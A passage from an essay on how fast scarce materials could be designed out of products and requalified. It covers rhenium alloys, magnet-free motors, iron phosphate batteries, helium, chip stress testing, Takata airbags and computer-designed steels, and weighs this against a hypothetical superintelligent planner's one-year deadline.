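General Electric (GE) responded with new alloys. Lipmann (2010), a rhenium trader, lists N515, with 1.5% rhenium, half as much as a conventional second-generation alloy, and N500, with none. *Rhenium reduction* (Fink, Miller and Konitzer, 2010), a paper by GE engineers, reports that an alloy with much less rhenium has second-generation properties. By its account, halving the rhenium reduced strength little or not at all compared with the alloy being replaced. But the new alloy can't run as hot as third-generation alloys,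 whose extra rhenium lets them withstand higher temperatures. A rhenium-free alloy sacrifices more performance, so it suits blades that run cooler or carry less load. GE used to design one alloy for many parts, but to save rhenium it had to tailor alloys to particular parts.

Rhenium had reached a record price by September 2007, and GE described the new alloy in January 2010. If GE began the work then, it took a little over two years, though GE may well have started earlier. The alloy also had to pass manufacturing trials and engine tests. This case comes closest of these to the target. The alloy used half as much rhenium for roughly the same performance, but took perhaps two or three times the time allowed.

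GE also recycled more by remelting scrap from casting, recovering rhenium from grinding dust and collecting worn-out blades. Engine makers can do this because they keep control of the blades through long service contracts. Cimprich and colleagues find that reuse and recycling offset much, but not all, of the growth in demand for newly mined rhenium in the 2010s.

In the growth scenarios, recycling old products would contribute almost nothing. For example, if blades lasted ten years and production doubled every year, the blades coming back for recycling would amount to about a thousandth of current production. Factory scrap would still help because it comes back within weeks. An alloy that needs less rhenium would also help.

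### Motors without rare earth magnets

The strength of a permanent magnet limits how small the motor around it can be. A good neodymium magnet has a remanence, the magnetisation it keeps on its own, of about 1.3 tesla. Ferrite magnets, which are mostly iron oxide and contain no rare earths, have a remanence of about 0.4 tesla. The useful energy a magnet can supply per unit of volume is at most its remanence squared divided by four times the magnetic permeability of empty space. This limit is about 340 kilojoules per cubic metre for neodymium, more than ten times the 32 for ferrite.

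Designers can use more ferrite magnet and steer its field through shaped steel, so a motor with ferrite magnets doesn't have to be ten times as large. If the field between the rotor and the surrounding windings were half as strong, for example, the rotor would need about twice the volume to produce the same torque with the same density of current around it.

Other motors have no permanent magnets. In an induction motor, the changing field of the outer windings drives a current in the rotor, which makes the rotor magnetic. In a wound-rotor motor, brushes or a rotating transformer supply that current. Tesla's first cars used induction motors, and BMW and Renault sell electric cars with wound rotors. These designs replace the magnets with copper or aluminium conductors, and the current in the rotor wastes energy as heat. If a motor's efficiency fell from 95% to 93% (again illustrative), the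 battery would have to supply about 2% more energy for the same work. That matters little in a car, but the extra size and heat are more serious in a robot's elbow. A heavier motor in the forearm also requires a stronger one in the shoulder.

A strong magnet without rare earths looks like an unexplored option rather than a physical impossibility. Pure iron can hold more magnetisation than the neodymium compound, and its theoretical maximum energy would be nearly twice as high if that magnetisation stayed fixed in one direction. But iron's magnetisation turns too easily. Rare earth atoms hold it in place, and platinum can too, but platinum is too expensive to be a useful replacement. Researchers have worked on other iron compounds, such as iron nitride, and a better designer might find one that works.

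Sometimes a redesign removes the motor as well. In 2014, computer hard disks accounted for about 16% of spending on neodymium magnets, according to Cimprich and colleagues. That share has since fallen as solid-state drives, which have no moving parts and need no rare earths, have replaced hard disks. The change reduced demand for magnets but increased demand for memory chips. Nobody has an equivalent for a robot's limbs, which have to move.

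### Batteries without nickel and cobalt

Most electric cars used to run on lithium batteries whose positive electrode contained nickel and usually cobalt. The main alternative uses iron phosphate, which contains neither. It stores less energy for its weight, partly because the iron phosphate crystal is bulky for the amount of lithium it can release and partly because each cell gives about 3.2 volts instead of about 3.7. Better manufacturing can't change the weight of the atoms or change the voltage much.

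Engineers recovered some of the difference by redesigning the pack. In older packs, cells sit inside boxes called modules, and the casings and supports take up much of the space. Cell-to-pack designs leave out the modules to fit more cells in the same space, as Digital Today explains. Suppose an iron-phosphate cell holds 30% less energy per litre than a nickel one, and the new design raises the cells' share of the pack's volume from 55% to 70% (illustrative figures). The new pack then holds only about 11% less energy than the old nickel pack. A nickel pack could use much the same design, so the chemical difference remains. But if 11% less energy is enough for most drivers, they no longer need nickel.

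Iron phosphate batteries made up over half of the world's electric-car batteries in 2025, measured by capacity, and over 90% of the batteries that store energy for power grids, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026). They were on average more than 40% cheaper than nickel-based batteries. In China, more than 80% of the electric cars sold between January and November 2025 used iron phosphate batteries, InsideEVs reports.

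The switch to iron phosphate batteries is the largest success among these cases, though low cost and safety drove it at least as much as any shortage. It was also slow, coming long after researchers identified the material as a battery electrode in the 1990s. The new batteries still need about as much lithium. They also depend more heavily on China, which has almost all of the world's capacity to make them and has imposed export controls on key battery components since 2023. Korean companies are investing in iron phosphate, but they face cheaper Chinese producers in an oversupplied market. The IEA notes that many makers of the electrode material are losing money, so the present price may not last.

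### No other liquid at four kelvin

Sealed MRI scanners need very little helium, but that small amount is the hardest to replace. At ordinary pressure, helium boils at 4.2 kelvin. Hydrogen has the next lowest boiling point, at about 20 kelvin, and freezes at about 14. Every other stable substance also freezes well above 4 kelvin. Helium atoms are so light and attract one another so weakly that, at ordinary pressure, they stay liquid even close to absolute zero. The periodic table has no gaps for an undiscovered element like helium, and molecules attract one another more strongly than helium atoms do. Theory therefore effectively rules out a different liquid coolant at that temperature, however capable the designer.

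In principle, superconducting magnets can work without liquid helium. The refrigerators on sealed magnets still compress and expand helium gas, but they reuse the same gas. Some superconductors also work at higher temperatures, and magnets made from them need no liquid helium, as Friebe points out. These materials are harder to make into long, reliable wires than niobium-titanium is. Physicists haven't agreed on an upper limit to the temperature at which a material can superconduct, so a planner would have many unexplored options.

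Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from silicon wafers. Light gases conduct heat best, and only hydrogen is lighter than helium, but hydrogen burns and reacts with other materials. Neon is as inert as helium, but its atoms are five times as heavy and it conducts heat about a third as well. It might also cost 10,000 times as much, according to the physicist Moses Chan in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). The chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that helium has basically no true substitute in nearly all its uses, so the options are to replace the whole technology or redesign it to use less helium.

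So far, the chip industry seems mostly to be waiting for helium supplies to recover. Hayes hadn't heard of any plants closing, and the memory maker SK Hynix said early in the crisis that it had enough stock and several suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. The industry can probably get through this shortage as firms got through earlier ones, by drawing on stocks and buying from other sellers. But if chip production doubled every year, the industry would need to capture and reuse much more of its helium, or find processes that require less.

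### What the redesigns need instead

| Scarce input | Problem with a direct swap | Redesign | What it needs more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Aluminium wire of the same size overheats | Thicker wires, different joints | Space, insulation, electricity for smelting |
| Helium in MRI | No other liquid at 4 kelvin | Cooling through solid metal | Reliable power, control electronics |
| Rhenium | Other alloys creep faster | Alloys tailored to particular blades | Design and testing |
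| Rare earth magnets | Ferrite is far weaker | Current in the rotor instead of magnets | Copper or aluminium, space, energy |
| Nickel and cobalt | Iron phosphate stores less energy | Packs without modules | Weight, space, Chinese factories |
| Helium in chipmaking | Neon is too expensive | None in wide use | – |

Redesign succeeded at least partly in five of these six cases, although a direct swap would have failed or made the product noticeably worse. This proportion probably overstates how often redesign works, because people tend to write about the redesigns that worked. Of the metals that Graedel and colleagues rated badly, the cases cover only copper, rhenium and dysprosium, which helps neodymium magnets keep their strength when hot. Graedel and colleagues cite a 2012 study for the European Parliament, which found that most substitutes for critical materials were still in research and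 development and that few were ready for the market.

None of these redesigns is known to have gone from first idea to volume production within a year. But aluminium cables, iron-phosphate cells and motors without magnets are already in mass production, so a planner could spend the year adapting them and building more factories. *Sustainable metals*, an overview of a Royal Society meeting, suggests that over the next two to three decades, most scalable solutions from human engineers will probably use existing materials with modified equipment rather than new materials. A superintelligent planner might invent more new materials than human engineers would, but it could make a lot of progress without them.

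The redesigned products are often bulkier or less efficient. A grid battery can be heavy and a power cable can be thick, but a humanoid robot has to carry its own motors and batteries. The planner could therefore save scarce materials for the robots by removing them from stationary equipment. For example, the nickel that grid batteries no longer need could go into robot batteries. Like using up other slack, this would give only a one-off gain.

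## Why a changed part must be tested again

The low-rhenium alloy and the sealed magnet both had to pass requalification before they went into production. Checking that a new part works may take only minutes, but requalification tests for failures that a working sample doesn't show.

Some failures appear only after years of use, once metal has fatigued or moisture has seeped in. Others affect only a few units in a thousand, such as those in which a machine attached a wire badly. A part can also work well by itself but cause problems in other parts or later steps. *The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector* (Tyrwhitt Jones, 2023) reports that a silicone-based substitute used early in chipmaking can cause so many defects that later steps become impossible. The most advanced chips go through more than 2,000 steps. If each step spoiled one chip in 10,000, the factory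 would lose 18% of its output.

### One chip for cars

Chips for cars usually have to pass AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests for new chips and major changes to existing ones. Three carmakers founded the council that writes the tests, according to Renesas' *AEC-Q100 Qualification*. Power Integrations' *Q100 Qualification Test Plan* (2020) records the results for one power-supply controller chip. A factory in Japan made the silicon, and one in Thailand packaged and tested the chips.

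| Test | Conditions | Chips tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating life | 1,000 hours at 125°C | 231 | 0 |
| Damp heat, power on | 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85% humidity | 231 | 1 |
| Damp heat, power off | 96 hours at 130°C and 85% humidity | 231 | 0 |
| Temperature cycling | 1,700 cycles from −40°C to 125°C | 231 | 0 |
| Early failures | 48 hours at 125°C | 2,400 | 0 |
| Hot storage | 1,000 hours at 150°C | 45 | 0 |
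| Temperature cycling, power on | 1,000 cycles from −40°C to 125°C | 45 | 0 |

Each sample of 231 chips had 77 from each of three production lots, because lots can differ. Engineers also gave chips electrostatic shocks, pulled on their internal wires and checked that solder would stick to their pins.

One of 231 chips lost the connection to a pin after 1,000 hours of damp heat. Power Integrations traced the fault to the settings of the machine that attached the wires, and recorded a fix that it would make before shipping to customers. Requalification is meant to catch rare flaws like this one. When the company tested a closely related chip that December, it needed only 77 chips from one lot for most of the tests, and it reused the earlier results for wire strength.

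Only employees of Power Integrations signed the form. Chipmakers test their own chips against AEC-Q100, and each customer decides whether to accept the results, usually through the production part approval process (PPAP). The supplier sends a one-page warrant and documents about the design and production process, often with sample parts. At Littelfuse, which makes fuses and other components, a supplier-quality or supplier-development engineer signs the warrant for parts the company buys. Assembly Magazine explains that a small change may need only a new warrant, while a major one needs a new production run. In that case, the production line has to exist before anyone can approve the part, however quickly it was designed.

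The customer may also need permission from its own customer, as suppliers did from carmakers when Nexperia's chips ran short.

### How much of the time is testing

The 1,000-hour tests take six weeks and can run side by side. At two temperature cycles an hour, a chamber would finish 1,700 cycles in five weeks. Some makers test for longer. Onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2018) reports a test of 2,016 hours, or twelve weeks, at 125°C with no failures among 231 chips. TopLine's *Qual Flow Chart for AEC-Q101* (2011), which covers simpler components, allows 102 days for 1,000 temperature cycles.

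Paperwork can take as long. ZVEI's *Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2024), a guideline from the German electronics industry association, requires a supplier to give formal notice when it moves production to another factory, even if it expects no effect on the chip. If the customer has to evaluate only the component, the guideline allows 12 weeks, with four for evaluation and documentation and eight for two rounds of replies and closing the file. If the customer also has to test the chip on a circuit board, evaluation takes 12 weeks and the total rises to 20. A change that could affect a whole product, such as an engine controller, has no standard limit.

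PPAP documents take another one to five weeks at the materials company Gore, according to its *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview*. Notifying customers adds more time. The cable maker LEONI asks its suppliers for six months' notice of a technical change, according to its *Part Change Notification* (2024). NXP promises its customers 90 days' notice and treats 30 days without a reply as acceptance, according to its *Change Management and Customer Communication*.

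A superintelligent planner in charge of every firm involved could eliminate most of the correspondence and notice periods. It would still have to wait for three lots of chips to be made and then tested. Tyrwhitt Jones estimates that making and testing a leading chip takes about 26 weeks. Adding six weeks of stress tests would leave less than five months of the year for design, tooling and mistakes. A simple power chip takes less time to make, so a change to one could probably fit comfortably within a year.

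### What a test without failures proves

If a fraction p of all chips would fail a test, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n pass, the maker can rule out, with 90% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 10%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Chips that must all pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 3% | 76 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 20 per million | about 115,000 |

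Testing three lots of 77 can therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and testing one lot can show only that it is below about 3%. ZVEI's *Fact Sheet Robustness Validation* (2012) calls this level of precision far too coarse for modern cars. European-built cars contain at least 2,000 simple chips on average, according to S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?*. If 1% of those chips failed, the average car would have about 20 failures. Even if only 20 per million failed, about 4% of cars would have a failed chip.

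Cars do much better than a 1% failure rate, so most of the assurance must come from other sources, mainly careful control of production and experience with similar chips already in cars. A new recipe has no such experience behind it. Makers also need a failure rate well below 1% to pass the tests reliably. If a chip had a 0.1% chance of failing each of the four tests that use 231 chips, its maker would get through all four without a failure only 40% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, the maker would need a failure rate of around 0.01%.

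ZVEI recommends testing until the chips fail. In its example, 50 of 77 chips fail within 3,000 hours. A curve fitted to those failures predicts that 20 per million would fail in the first 1,000 hours, though the true figure could be as high as about 800. This method needs far fewer chips than the 115,000 in the table, but takes three times as long. It also works only for wear that eventually affects every chip. It would probably miss a badly attached wire in one chip out of a thousand.

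### How weeks in an oven stand for years

A planner with plenty of chips could test ten times as many for a tenth of the time. That would help it find rare flaws, but not a fault that takes 1,000 hours to develop. To find slow faults sooner, engineers speed up the damage, usually with heat. The Arrhenius formula estimates by how much:

Acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of damage, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. ZVEI suggests using 0.7 eV for E when a maker has no better figure. With that value, for a chip that runs at 55°C (328 K) and is tested at 125°C (398 K), E/k is about 8,123 and 1/T₁ − 1/T₂ is about 0.000536. Their product is about 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 78, so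 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to about 78,000 hours, or nearly nine years, of continuous use.

Chips often run hotter than that. The chipmaker MPS (2022) gives an example with 12,000 hours of driving at an average chip temperature of 87°C. The same formula gives an acceleration of only 8.6, so the test would need about 1,400 hours. For a car, 12,000 hours is a little over two hours a day for 15 years. A robot that worked around the clock would reach 12,000 hours in 500 days.

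The result also depends heavily on E, which ZVEI says can range from 0.25 to 1.9 eV. A test of 1,000 hours at 125°C represents less than seven months at 55°C if E is 0.25 eV, but more than 15,000 years if E is 1.9 eV. E depends on the kind of damage, so a maker who doesn't know which kind will end the chip's life doesn't know how many years the test represents.

For temperature cycling, the acceleration factor is the temperature swing in the test divided by the swing in use, raised to a power that depends on the material. In ZVEI's example, the temperature swings by 200 degrees in the test and 75 degrees in the car, and the power is 3, so each test cycle is equivalent to about 19 cycles in use. A part that goes through two cycles a day for 15 years goes through 10,950 cycles, which the test covers in 577.

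According to the Arrhenius formula, 17 hours at 225°C would age a chip as much as 1,000 hours at 125°C. But the plastic around a chip softens well below 225°C, and the metals inside the chip react with one another, so it would probably fail for reasons that would never arise in a car. Heat also speeds up damage with a high activation energy much more than damage with a low one, so a very hot test could destroy the chip before the fault that matters had time to develop.

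AEC-Q100 allows somewhat hotter tests. According to a table from ASM International, a maker can replace 1,000 hours of storage at 150°C with 500 hours at 175°C. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the hotter test would need only about 340 hours to match the original, so the 500 hours include a margin. onsemi tested powered chips in damp heat for 192 hours at 130°C, instead of the 1,000 hours at 85°C that Power Integrations used. A planner could save some weeks with hotter tests, but could not cut them to hours without better knowledge of how each part fails.

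### Chemicals, aircraft and medicines

PFAS are a large family of very stable fluorine compounds that chip factories use in lubricants, coatings and the light-sensitive films that pattern chips. Tyrwhitt Jones estimated how long it would take to replace them, in a report for a consortium of chip and equipment makers that drew on a questionnaire to its members and on past replacements. The change takes three to four years if a suitable alternative already exists and the factory needs no new equipment. It takes from three to more than ten years if equipment or processes have to change. If someone first has to invent the alternative, it takes from five to more than 25 years, and success isn't guaranteed.

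The industry was arguing against a ban, so it had a reason to give long estimates. In the same debate, the European chip association ESIA gave a range of 5 to 25 years, leaving out the three-year cases. But some causes of delay are physical. If a new chemical needed three full 26-week production trials in a row, they would take 18 months. Some changes also have to wait for others. For example, a factory can't settle on a new cleaning fluid until it has replaced all the PFAS lubricants that the fluid must remove.

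Tyrwhitt Jones lists other causes that have little to do with physics: shortages of test laboratories and trained engineers, late samples, new part numbers and drawings, and old stock that suppliers want to use up first. For a change to the material around a finished chip, customers need to start requalification at least one to two years ahead, and in some cases more than six. The estimates don't separate out the time the chips spend under test, but for the simplest changes it may well be less than half of the total.

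Aircraft materials need longer physical tests. Turbine blades creep over thousands of hours, and a 10,000-hour creep test takes almost 14 months. For parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft, engineers normally use a strength that they are 95% confident at least 99% of the material exceeds. If they assume nothing about how strength varies, they need 299 samples to reach that confidence. They can test the samples side by side, so the number of samples adds less delay than the length of each test. Tests on finished parts and whole engines come later, partly because the design of those parts and engines depends on the earlier results.

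Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan normally want twelve months of storage data from three batches before they approve a new medicine. Trials in people usually take years, but much of that time goes on recruiting patients, analysing results and deciding whether to pay for the next stage. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech went from a published virus genome to American authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine in eleven months, although the main trial had more than 40,000 participants. They overlapped the stages and built up production before they knew the result. They also drew on years of earlier research, and the trial reached a result quickly because so many people were catching the virus.

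| Change | Time physically under test | Other time |
|---|---|---|
| Car chip | 6–15 weeks | 8 weeks of correspondence, up to 6 months' notice |
| Existing substitute for a chipmaking chemical | About 26 weeks per full production trial | Most of the rest of 3–4 years |
| Turbine alloy | About 14 months for a 10,000-hour creep test | Waiting for test rigs, certification |
| New medicine | 12 months of storage, plus trials | Recruitment, funding decisions, regulatory review |

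A planner could save the most time on chips and chipmaking chemicals, because so much of the delay there is organisational. Unless a new turbine alloy could do without the long creep test, it would miss the one-year deadline even if the planner eliminated every queue.

### Takata's airbag propellant

Even long tests can miss a fault. An airbag inflator burns a solid propellant to fill the bag with gas within a few hundredths of a second. Around 2000, the Japanese supplier Takata began using ammonium nitrate as the propellant, which is cheap and makes a compact inflator but is sensitive to moisture. Its crystals also change structure and volume at everyday temperatures, so Takata added a stabiliser. Years later, some of the inflators burst in crashes and threw metal fragments at occupants. The faulty inflators have killed more than two dozen people in the United States alone, and carmakers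 have recalled tens of millions of vehicles.

Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* found that an inflator burst only when it had no drying agent, let in moisture, and went through repeated hot cycles over a long period. The *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, written for the American road-safety regulator, found that three independent laboratories broadly agreed on this. Takata (2016) itself described moisture moving through the inflator over about a decade.

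*Status on root cause investigation on airbag inflator failure mode* (2016) describes work for Takata at Fraunhofer ICT, a German research institute. In the usual checks, the researchers found no problem with the propellant's stabilised crystals or chemical stability. But pores had formed inside the propellant, so it burned too fast.

Inflator makers test for heat, humidity and temperature changes, generally over weeks or months. Ten years of daily warming and cooling make about 3,650 cycles, which a test chamber could complete in eleven weeks at two an hour. But moisture would then have only eleven weeks, instead of ten years, to seep in and spread through the propellant. Engineers could have started the test with damp propellant, but only if they already suspected moisture.

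Takata's dishonesty also played a part. Some of its inflators had burst in tests, but it hid the results and gave carmakers false test data. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to wire fraud in an American court for doing so. Better tests would not have helped the carmakers if Takata had hidden those results too.

A fault this slow to appear would be especially awkward in a very fast expansion. If production doubled every year, nearly all the parts in use would still be fairly new when the first ones failed. The planner would have some time to act, but replacing all the parts in use would take all of the next year's production.

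### Tin whiskers

Tin whiskers are thin crystals that grow out of a tin surface, sometimes to several millimetres, and can short-circuit neighbouring contacts. Engineers have known about them since about 1950. Adding a few per cent of lead prevents most of them, so for decades electronics makers plated contacts with a tin-lead alloy. The European Union restricted lead in most electronics from July 2006, for health and environmental reasons, and many makers switched to almost pure tin.

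The usual 1,000 hours in a hot oven are a poor test for whiskers. Mechanical stress in the tin makes them grow, and high heat relaxes that stress, so they often grow faster near room temperature. The industry therefore introduced tests in which samples spend months in warm, damp air or go through repeated temperature cycles before someone measures the whiskers under a microscope. But no formula reliably converts the results into years of use. A whisker may start to grow after days or years, and two batches of plating that look identical can behave differently.

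The hazard existed before the ban. The Galaxy IV satellite, which carried most American pager messages, failed in 1998, and investigators blamed whiskers on tin-plated parts. In 2011 NASA engineers found that a whisker had caused a short circuit in the accelerator pedal sensor of a Toyota Camry. Nobody knows how many other products have failed this way, because the current from a short circuit can burn the whisker away.

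Most consumer electronics coped with the change, helped by a layer of nickel under the tin or by heat treatment after plating. Manufacturers of aircraft and military equipment had more trouble. The European rules exempted them, but suppliers stopped making many parts with lead, so those manufacturers had to accept pure tin or pay to have the contacts recoated. Parts that had been changed and requalified for phones and computers were also going into aircraft. A planner would have known about whiskers from the published research but would still have had to find out how fast they grew on each new plating.

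### The case for looser rules

Takata and tin whiskers are reasons to test for longer, or at least differently, but many existing rules are based more on habit than on calculated risk. ZVEI traces AEC-Q100 to American military standards from the 1960s, which the car industry borrowed because it lacked experience. In the mid-1980s, carmakers' suppliers commonly tested only 6 to 24 units, according to a later ZVEI handbook. In *MIL-PRF-38535 vs. AEC-Q100*, Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues compare the car standard with its current military counterpart and find that only the car standard requires a test for stress migration, the slow movement of metal inside a chip. Presumably, at least one of these standards is stricter or laxer than it needs to be.

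Some firms have already replaced fixed rules with tests based on how they will use the part. ZVEI reports that these firms saved time and money, dropped costly old requirements and approved alternative parts faster during supply problems. ZVEI was promoting the method, so its account may be a little optimistic. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2021), an international guideline, also lets makers use flexible sample sizes to reduce costs while keeping reasonable reliability.

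People who approve parts have little reason to take risks, because they may lose their jobs for approving a bad part, while few people notice if they delay a good one. In a severe shortage, the delay can cost more than the failures it prevents. Suppose a robot factory has to stop for three months to test a new gearbox, and there is a 5% chance of a fault that would require replacing every gearbox (illustrative figures). Waiting makes sense only if the replacement would cost more than 20 times as much as the delay. That seems unlikely for a warehouse robot that stops safely when it breaks. Waiting is much easier to justify for an airbag, because a faulty one can kill people.

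A strict decision is also hard to check afterwards. General Motors paid Orbital ATK to artificially age its own versions of the Takata inflators, a programme Blomquist reviewed in a later report. The company argued from the results that it didn't need to recall them. The regulator rejected the argument in 2020, and General Motors had to recall about six million vehicles in the United States. Once mechanics had replaced the inflators, nobody could find out how many would have burst.

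## How far prediction could replace experiments

The time needed to get a changed part from first idea to full production is roughly the sum of four terms:

Total time = design time ÷ s + testing + tooling + ramp-up

Suppose human engineers take 24 months to bring a new robot joint to full production, with 6 for design, 9 for testing, 6 for tooling and 3 for ramp-up, when the new production line works up to full output (illustrative figures). A planner that designed ten times faster than people would cut the total to 18.6 months. Instant design would cut it to 18, which still misses a one-year deadline by six months.

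In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to develop. The formula is a simple way to start on the second question, because each product has its own four numbers. A planner that designs well should be good at predicting how its designs will behave, which could shorten testing too.

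Engineers spend much of their testing time repeating tests after a design fails and they change it. If each round takes t months and a design passes with probability p, testing takes t ÷ p months on average. The joint's nine months of testing could consist of three-month rounds, each with a one-in-three chance of passing. If better prediction raised that chance to 90%, testing would take 3.3 months on average, and the whole change would take 12.3 months with instant design. Even with perfect prediction, the change would still take 12 months if someone required one confirming round.

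A 90% chance of passing is hard to reach, because a joint has to meet many requirements at once, such as carrying its load, staying cool and keeping its oil in. A planner that was 90% sure of meeting each of ten independent requirements would have only a 35% chance of meeting them all, about the same as the human engineers in the example. To have a 90% chance of meeting them all, it would need to be about 99% sure of each one.

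### Two steels designed by computer

The best record of what prediction can do for a structural material comes from QuesTek, an American company that has designed alloys by calculation since 1997. It uses a chain of models that starts with quantum calculations of how atoms bind and ends with simulations of how a large ingot solidifies. *Computational Materials Design* (Olson, 2011) gives a timeline for Ferrium S53, a QuesTek stainless steel for aircraft landing gear. Most landing gear steel needs a coating of cadmium, a carcinogen, to prevent corrosion.

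The project started in December 1999, and the design took two and a half years. By June 2002, the sixth series of trial alloys had met all the mechanical goals. The steel first flew eight and a half years later, in December 2010, in the landing gear of a T-38 training jet.

The calculations were already quick. To find out how much small errors in the recipe would matter, QuesTek ran its model 1,000 times with slightly different amounts of seven elements, which took 12 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor of the time. Even so, the fourth production heat (one batch of molten steel) missed its specification in September 2006 and was scrapped. By October, QuesTek had used its models to readjust the process, and six more heats had been made by the following February.

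Aircraft designers take the minimum strength of a metal from an industry handbook, which requires data from ten production lots. *Surface Finishing and Repair Issues for Sustaining New Military Aircraft* records that the submission for the steel S53 contained more than 1,200 measurements. The first four heats took 20 months. At the pace of the next six, all ten would have taken about seven months, so the furnaces weren't what slowed this step. Parts made from the steel then had to pass separate tests. The T-38's landing gear finished its fatigue tests in May 2009 and its final strength tests in August, but the component wasn't approved until a year later.

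QuesTek developed its next steel of this kind, Ferrium M54, faster. The US Navy wanted a better steel for landing gear, and eventually used M54 for the hook shank of its T-45 training jet, the arm holding the hook that catches a cable on an aircraft carrier's deck. The *Materials Innovation Case Study*, commissioned by NIST, the American standards institute, divides the work into four stages.

| Stage | Approximate length | Main work |
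|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 months | Calculating and choosing the composition |
| Development | 28 months | Small melts, a 1,500-pound trial heat, heat treatment |
| Manufacturing | 54 months | Three 12-ton heats, forging and machining trials, first three parts |
| Deployment | 16 months | First production order |

Design was about 8% of the total, so instant design would still have left more than eight years. AIST's *QuesTek's High Performance Ferrium® M54® Steel Qualified for Navy T-45 Aircraft* (2014) says that materials for parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft usually take 10 to 20 years to develop and qualify, if they succeed at all. It gives QuesTek's own count of six years for M54, while NIST counts seven. Both are shorter than usual. M54 flew a little under eight years after the project began, compared with eleven for S53.

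Some of that improvement came from replacing tests with predictions. QuesTek used data from three heats, together with a model of how the steel's properties vary, to predict the minimum strengths that ten heats would later establish. The Navy trusted the prediction enough to pay for three hook shanks and their rig tests before the steel was in the handbook. The remaining heats were still required, but the next step no longer had to wait for them. Prediction did not replace the rig tests, which qualified the M54 part for 2,300 landings, compared with 1,020 for the old steel. Nobody seems to have proposed computing that number instead.

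Prediction also failed in places. The machining trials used M54 at a hardness of 40 on the Rockwell scale, but the hook shanks had a hardness of 54, and their thin walls vibrated under the cutter. A better planner might have seen that the trial was too easy. In NIST's account, though, the main delays came from QuesTek waiting for each round of government funding and for a gap in the schedules of commercial steelmakers and forges. A superintelligent planner in a special economic zone could remove both waits, at least if the zone had spare furnaces. Ten heats at S53's best pace would still take more than half of a one-year deadline, before forging, machining and rig tests.

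### What the equations leave out

A large enough computer could in principle predict when a gearbox will fail, because physicists know the laws that govern its atoms, but simulating those atoms directly is impractical. The simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a 1,000-hour test would take about 3.6 × 10²¹ steps. A computer that managed a billion steps a second would need more than 100,000 years.

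Engineers instead use coarser models with constants taken from measurements, such as the activation energy in the Arrhenius formula. AI can learn better approximations than people have found, but it needs examples of the kind of failure it is predicting. It also needs data on the state of the part, because even a perfect model of damp propellant would not reveal that one factory had been sealing its inflators badly.

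Reed (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that the data an AI would need for most skills doesn't exist until somebody acts in the real world, so neither more efficient learning nor simulation can supply it. Reed expects that an AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at its own tests and at little else. Reed warns that the claims are "bombastic", and the best examples involve markets, where the outcome depends on preferences that nobody has revealed yet. The argument is weaker for manufacturing, because the physics that governs a gearbox is already known and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

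A model has no data to learn from on failures that nobody has seen before, such as the slow damage to Takata's propellant. After the first such case, engineers know what to look for and can include it in their models. A planner's predictions should therefore be most reliable for parts that closely resemble existing ones, and least reliable for the radically new designs that the growth scenarios depend on.

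### Searching for new materials

Two results published in late 2023 suggested that making new materials might soon become routine with AI. Google DeepMind released GNoME, a machine-learning system that estimates a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms, and a list of about 380,000 new crystals it predicted would be stable. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, then checked the products with X-rays.

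Chemists disputed both results. One group reanalyzed A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made nothing new. According to the group, the software had misread the patterns, and some of the products were known compounds or versions of them with less neatly ordered atoms. A-Lab's team defended the laboratory's overall performance. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence that its crystals would be useful. They pointed out that many contained scarce radioactive elements, which would not help manufacturers avoid a bottleneck. No material from either project appears to have reached volume production.

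Stability is a modest goal for manufacturing, because it only means that a crystal won't break down into other compounds. Manufacturers also need to know how to make the crystal by the tonne, whether it will crack, and how it will behave after ten years next to copper. Easy prediction of one property produces a very long list of candidates, each of which then has to wait for every other test.

The recent result that has got furthest is much narrower. Stoke Space, an American rocket company, needed an alloy for an engine in which hot, high-pressure oxygen would ignite ordinary metals. QuesTek announced that it had worked out the composition and processing of a printable alloy "within months" and that the alloy was fully qualified. This is QuesTek's own account and covers only one engine, but the alloy came much closer to meeting the one-year deadline than either steel did.

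Prediction saved time on the Stoke alloy because the other terms in the delay formula were unusually small, and these circumstances probably helped as much as the software. As with Tesla's microcontrollers, one company designed the engine and could approve the change. A printer can also make parts without dies or forging tools. A rocket engine runs for only minutes at a time, while a robot's gearbox runs all day for years, so a test stand can put the engine through many flights' worth of use in a few hours.

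### Proteins that bind their targets

Prediction has come far in protein design, where laboratories can check it quickly. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, a specialised model, and used it to design proteins that bind to five targets involved in cancer and immunity. The computer search took days instead of months. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could do similar work by reasoning and writing code.

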